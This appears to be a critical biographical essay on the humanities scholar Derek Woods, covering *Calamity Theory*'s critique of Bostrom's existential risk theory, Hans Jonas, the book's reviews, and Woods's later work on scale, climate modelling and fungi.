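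Their better reply is about irreversible mistakes. Brassier values people's ability to revise their own condition, but some of the technologies he would use might escape human control and end that ability. Schuster and Woods insist that the ability "must not be made into something unrevisable". The argument is strong, and Bostrom could accept it, because permanence is part of his own definition of an existential risk. But it doesn't count against a treatment for ageing that people could stop taking.

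### The end of the universe, and Hans Jonas

Brassier also holds that extinction is certain, because the sun will die and matter will eventually fall apart. He therefore denies that an awareness of death can give human life its meaning. Schuster and Woods reject this conclusion but use the certainty of extinction to criticize existential risk theorists, who they say either ignore the inevitable end or set themselves a nearer deadline without saying so.

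Greaves deals with this by adding the word "premature" to her definition. She accepts that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and says the catastrophe would be dying out early.

The certainty of the end is a problem for Schuster and Woods too. They write that even transhuman minds would have to reckon with it. If so, those minds would still be finite, and Bostrom's future would not be free of the existential condition.

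They then question the physics, less successfully. They treat challenges to cosmic inflation as challenges to heat death, but heat death does not depend on inflation. Inflation is a theory about the universe's first instant, while heat death is the universe's expected running down over an immense time. The cyclic models they mention would avoid a final end, but only a minority of cosmologists favour such models.

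For a positive view, Woods and Schuster turn to Hans Jonas, a Jewish student of Heidegger's. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that modern technology had changed ethics, because people could now destroy conditions that earlier philosophers took for granted. Human beings are capable of having duties, and he thought they had a duty to keep that capacity in existence. This duty requires that there be people in the future, but not that anyone make them perfect or immortal. Jonas wrote that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible."

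Jonas's rule would forbid most of the disasters Bostrom fears. They disagree mainly about what humanity owes itself once it has survived. Jonas's view is more modest and, on the face of it, more defensible, but someone who thinks suffering and early death are evils could still ask why people should stop at survival.

Schuster and Woods agree with Jonas only in part. He wanted a habitable world "through all future time", while they would almost rather choose arbitrary, middling periods, such as the hundred thousand years in Michael Madsen's *Into Eternity*, a documentary about storing nuclear waste. They find the idea of managing risk on a cosmic scale absurd, which fits Woods's distrust of smooth zooms. They are even open to some kinds of superintelligence, if these would give people more scope to care for one another.

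### Reception

Some scholars inside the field were making similar criticisms. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that existential risk scholars will recommend measures that do more harm than good. They want their colleagues to state their moral and empirical assumptions, learn from risk assessment in other fields, use a wider range of approaches and make their judgements more democratic. Their criticisms overlap with what Schuster and Woods say about surveillance and authoritarian rule, but Cremer and Kemp want to improve the study of existential risk, and their recommendations don't require accepting an existentialist account of the self.

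Schuster kept working on the subject. In 2022 he gave talks at Heidelberg and at Cambridge, which has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That year he also published "Another Letter from Utopia Is Possible" on Alienocene, the site that had published Woods's essay on fungi. His own book on last animals, *What Is Extinction?*, came out in 2023.

*Calamity Theory* had at least two reviews in scholarly journals. One appeared in Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective and is almost certainly Adam Riggio's eleven-page "The Weak-Willed Heart of Transhumanism's Dreaming", listed in the contents of *Volume 11, Issue 6* (2022). The reviewer thought it fruitful to use existentialism against Bostrom, but called the shared term a "coincidence of word choice" and saw a central irony in the book.

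Mark Bould, a professor of film and literature, reviewed *Calamity Theory* for *American Literary History* (*Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*, 2023). He opened with rising carbon dioxide, exhausted soil, acidifying oceans and military budgets that far exceed spending on the climate. He also wrote that "the sixth extinction continues apace", a loss that Bostrom had classed as endurable.

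## McMaster University and later work (2022 to 2026)

Woods left UBC in 2022, the year after *Calamity Theory* came out, for the Department of Communication Studies and Media Arts at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He probably started there the same year. By 2023 he was teaching the course *Media, Sustainability, and Climate Justice*, which he taught again in 2024.

He is also an associate member of McMaster's English department and belongs to the university's Centre for Climate Change, its Centre for Global Peace, Justice and Health, and the committee that steers its net zero carbon plans. According to McMaster, he still contributes to botanical research. He has published in *Forest Ecology and Management* and the film and media journal *JCMS*.

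Woods's stated aim is to get the sciences and humanities talking to each other "for the sake of anti-capitalist climate politics". Many scientists would join the conversation without accepting the politics. An atmospheric physicist can want emissions to fall quickly and think a carbon tax in a market economy is the best way to cut them. Woods also thinks even an urgent crisis calls for careful thought about the concepts, metaphors and stories people use to describe nature. This view is easier to accept, because a bad metaphor can lead people to the wrong remedy.

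### Scale critique applied to time

In "Scale Critique for the Anthropocene, Part Two", Woods returned to his 2014 argument and extended scale variance from size to time. He wanted to stop people from seeing deep time, the billions of years of the Earth's history, as "sublime, numerical, and continuous", or roughly, as one enormous, awe-inspiring number line.

Woods prefers to divide time into "temporal scale domains", spans with their own material processes and limits. For example, a forest fire burns for days, but the forest takes a century or more to grow back, so someone who watched only the fire would think the forest was gone permanently. He asks whether the timeframe of a story fits the process it is about.

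He reads the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould alongside a film. Gould suits the purpose because he denied that the history of life is just the result of everyday natural selection over a long time. Gould thought that mass extinctions followed different rules and could undo what selection had built up over millions of years.

The film is Michael Madsen's *Into Eternity*, about the tunnels that Finland is digging in bedrock to hold spent nuclear fuel for 100,000 years. Madsen addresses people who might one day open them, and his interviewees discuss whether to leave warnings or let everyone forget the place. Woods probably wrote the passage on the film in *Calamity Theory*, because he had already written about it in *Geomedia and Michael Madsen's Into Eternity* (Woods, 2021), a book chapter that came out three months before the joint book.

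The film's timeframe has some basis in physics. Plutonium-239, a long-lived substance in spent fuel, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent of it remains after 100,000 years. This is a much better reason for choosing a period than *Calamity Theory* offers, since Schuster and Woods were content for such periods to be arbitrary.

Even so, radioactive decay is an awkward example for a critic of smooth continuity. The same fraction of the remaining material in the fuel decays every 24,000 years, with no sudden break like that of the giant's thighbone. The 100,000-year limit depends partly on how much danger people will accept.

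Woods concludes that temporal scale domains "counteract the timelessness that accrues to ideologies of extinction". People who imagine the end of humanity often treat it as an event outside any particular period, after which there is nothing for ever. He has a point about how existential risk theorists talk about value, because they count everything that might have happened over billions of years as part of the loss. His criticism applies less well to their forecasts, which can cover a specific period. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, for example, cover the next hundred years.

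### Woods's own case against existential risk

Schuster and Woods do not distinguish their individual views in *Calamity Theory*, so their interview with The Good Robot is the best source for Woods's own thinking on the subject. In it, he listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the field's institutions, and the interview probably took place before the institute closed in April 2024.

The hosts ask all their guests what good technology is. Woods said he was "trying to think of something good", then answered that good technology should promote equality. He said inequality had got worse by many measures since the rise of the internet. Income gaps did widen inside the United States and many other countries, but incomes across the world as a whole became more equal, largely because China and India grew richer. Equality is also an incomplete test, because a cancer drug that only the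 rich can afford at first still saves lives.

He also wants designers to look for intelligence in the life around them instead of abstracting it from the Earth or leaving for other planets, which he regards as a continuation of colonialism. He admitted that this approach could become romantic and that nature isn't always good, but he preferred that risk to the alternative. Copying nature can't be enough by itself, because neural networks take their name and some of their design from the brain, and Woods would hardly count them as a turn towards nature. He seems to want something closer to a partnership, since he said that many species have to "participate in the project of good technology".

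#### Silicon Valley's money

Woods is interested in existential risk partly because of who funds it. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, have put millions of dollars into the field, and Woods thinks that studying it can teach people about "the ideology of Silicon Valley".

The history of the Oxford institute partly supports him. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Tom Ough traces its first grant to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who lived on his own island in Bermuda and gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Bostrom received only a small portion, enough to employ a few people for three years. But he was writing about existential risks by 2001, before he had any of this money, and Musk became a donor only after *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous. The billionaires chose an existing idea over others they could have funded, and their choice is better evidence about Silicon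 Valley than about whether Bostrom is right.

#### Superintelligence as goal and danger

Woods finds it ironic that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem", because it is the worst thing that could happen to humanity and also, in its good version, what humanity is supposed to become.

Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable, which Ough retells. Some sparrows go looking for an owl's egg, because an owl could help them build their nests. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle warns that they should learn to tame owls first, but the others don't listen.

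It is consistent to want an owl and fear it, as people do with fire. The irony is more damaging because Bostrom also counts never becoming posthuman as a disaster. Sensible sparrows might decide to do without an owl, but he thinks that the egg is extremely dangerous and that leaving it alone forever would be a catastrophe.

Woods adds that the field's writers keep changing what they want to protect, from intelligent life to humans to civilisation. The definitions support his point, since Bostrom's refers to intelligent life and Ord's to the potential of humanity. The difference would matter a great deal if machines replaced people and then flourished, because intelligent life from Earth would be doing well even though humanity had lost everything.

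#### One in six, or one in ten

Woods made two factual slips in the interview. He dated Bostrom's founding paper to "2003, I believe", but it came out in 2002. (In 2003 Bostrom published his argument that people might be living in a computer simulation.)

He also said that some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct this century. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives one in six as his estimate for all existential risks combined over the next hundred years. His estimate for AI alone is about one in ten, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by a researcher who signs as MichaelA. Ord's figures include extinction as well as a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

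The correction only slightly weakens Woods's argument. Ord still rates AI as a hundred times more dangerous, in this sense, than climate change or nuclear war, each of which he puts at about one in a thousand. He gives the same estimate for all other environmental damage, including biodiversity loss. MichaelA tentatively thought even that was too high.

MichaelA also couldn't tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate was meant to cover only machines that pursue their own goals, or also machines that obey a power-hungry owner. The second case should interest Woods more, given what he says about inequality.

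#### Genocide and history

Woods's angriest criticism is of how writers on existential risk treat past catastrophes. Bostrom and Ord define existential risk in a way that excludes genocides and the famines of the British Empire, and Woods said that writers in the field describe such events as "blips along the way" to a higher intelligence. He called this language "pretty offensive", even for people whose families were not among the victims.

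The exclusion is hard to avoid. Anyone defining human extinction belongs to a species that hasn't gone extinct, so no past event can qualify. But Bostrom chose his language, and Woods is right about it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called even the worst disasters in history, including the two world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he granted that they were tragic for the people they affected.

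Woods thinks it "strangely ahistorical" to use an imaginary future catastrophe to make real ones look small. He does not object to speculation, science fiction or planning for risk, but he said "to talk about the future well you have to be doing history".

Existential risk researchers do use history, though rarely the kind Woods means. Ord argues that natural extinction risks must be very low per century because humans have survived them for so long. This is a good argument about asteroids, but it doesn't help explain what happens when one group suddenly gains overwhelming power over another. Colonial history provides a great deal of evidence on that question. Woods didn't make this argument from colonial history on the podcast, where he mostly said that history should make definitions of existential risk more political. It would probably persuade more people in the field than the complaint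 about tone.

#### Which existential risk?

Woods said that the field is changing quickly and that *Calamity Theory* is mostly about its early philosophical model. Many people who now work under the same name analyse future threats and human suffering in ways that are useful to governments and don't rely on Bostrom's extreme version.

This concession exempts many people from his criticism. A researcher who studies how to feed a country after a nuclear war, for example, doesn't need a view on posthumanity. But Woods also pointed out that most people hear about existential risk through lectures and magazine articles that still follow the philosophical model, and he sees almost no attention to race or colonialism in them.

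### Climate models and the people who use them

On 12 May 2025 Woods gave a lecture in a series on scale at ICI Berlin. He took climate modelling as his main example and asked what working between different scales does to a scientist.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates what happens in each one from one time step to the next. It must represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, with a parameter, an approximate rule for its overall effect. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples the number needed to cover the globe and usually requires halving the time step too, so the model needs about eight times as much computation.

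Woods regards weather and climate as scales that differ in kind. People can feel weather, but they can't feel a thirty-year average of it. He thinks the tension between the two scales helps to form the scientist. He draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought of an individual as the result of an ongoing process. On this view, using grids and time steps partly makes modellers the kind of observers they are, so they don't start from a fixed "human scale" when they study the climate.

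The lecture corrects Woods's earlier work on scale. It also carries a political risk, which he acknowledged by asking what the formation of scientists means for scientific truth in a time of "post-truth media". Someone who denies climate change could misread the lecture as an admission that scientists merely see what their models have trained them to see. How people learn to use a model doesn't affect whether its forecasts come true, and anyone can check those forecasts against the temperature record.

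### Fungi, machine learning and three unfinished books

Woods has kept up his interest in fungi and the partnerships they form. His articles include *Prosthetic Symbiosis* (Woods, 2022), and he contributed a chapter on "weird fungi" to Campos and Patoine's *Life, Re-Scaled*. The chapter is about Jeff VanderMeer's novel *Annihilation*, in which a biologist finds sentences growing on a wall as living fungus, breathes in the spores and begins to change. The novel fits his work on both media and lichens. A current project, "Fungal Media in Canadian Cultures of Science", continues his work on fungi. He also wrote *Climate and Embodiment*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion to literature and climate.

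Another new project is called "Machine Learning and Biodiversity: Life under Platform Capitalism". Platform capitalism is an economy in which companies profit from owning the digital services that everyone else depends on. Apps can already identify plants from a photograph, and they do best with common species that many people have photographed. A program would have few photographs to learn from for a lichen as rare as the batwing vinyl, which someone still had to climb up and look for.

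Woods also belongs to a research network on sustainability in the global environmental humanities, with funding from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. His other research includes Marxist criticism of green technology and of carbon markets, in which companies trade emissions permits or credits.

He has three books in progress, *Trophic Time: A Media Theory of the Ecosystem*, *What Is Ecotechnology?* and *Scale Critique*. *Scale Critique* is probably the book on scale that he was already writing at UBC. *What Is Ecotechnology?*, once due in 2021, dates from his earlier years at Dartmouth. He told Below the Radar that those years in small-town New Hampshire had given him a lot of time "to write and sit alone".

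By May 2025 he was completing *Trophic Time*, a book about the concepts of the ecosystem and the Earth system ("trophic" means related to feeding, as in a food chain). According to his profile from his time at UBC, the older book, *What Is Ecotechnology?*, dealt partly with the influence of cybernetics on ecology and Earth system science, so some of it may well appear in *Trophic Time*.
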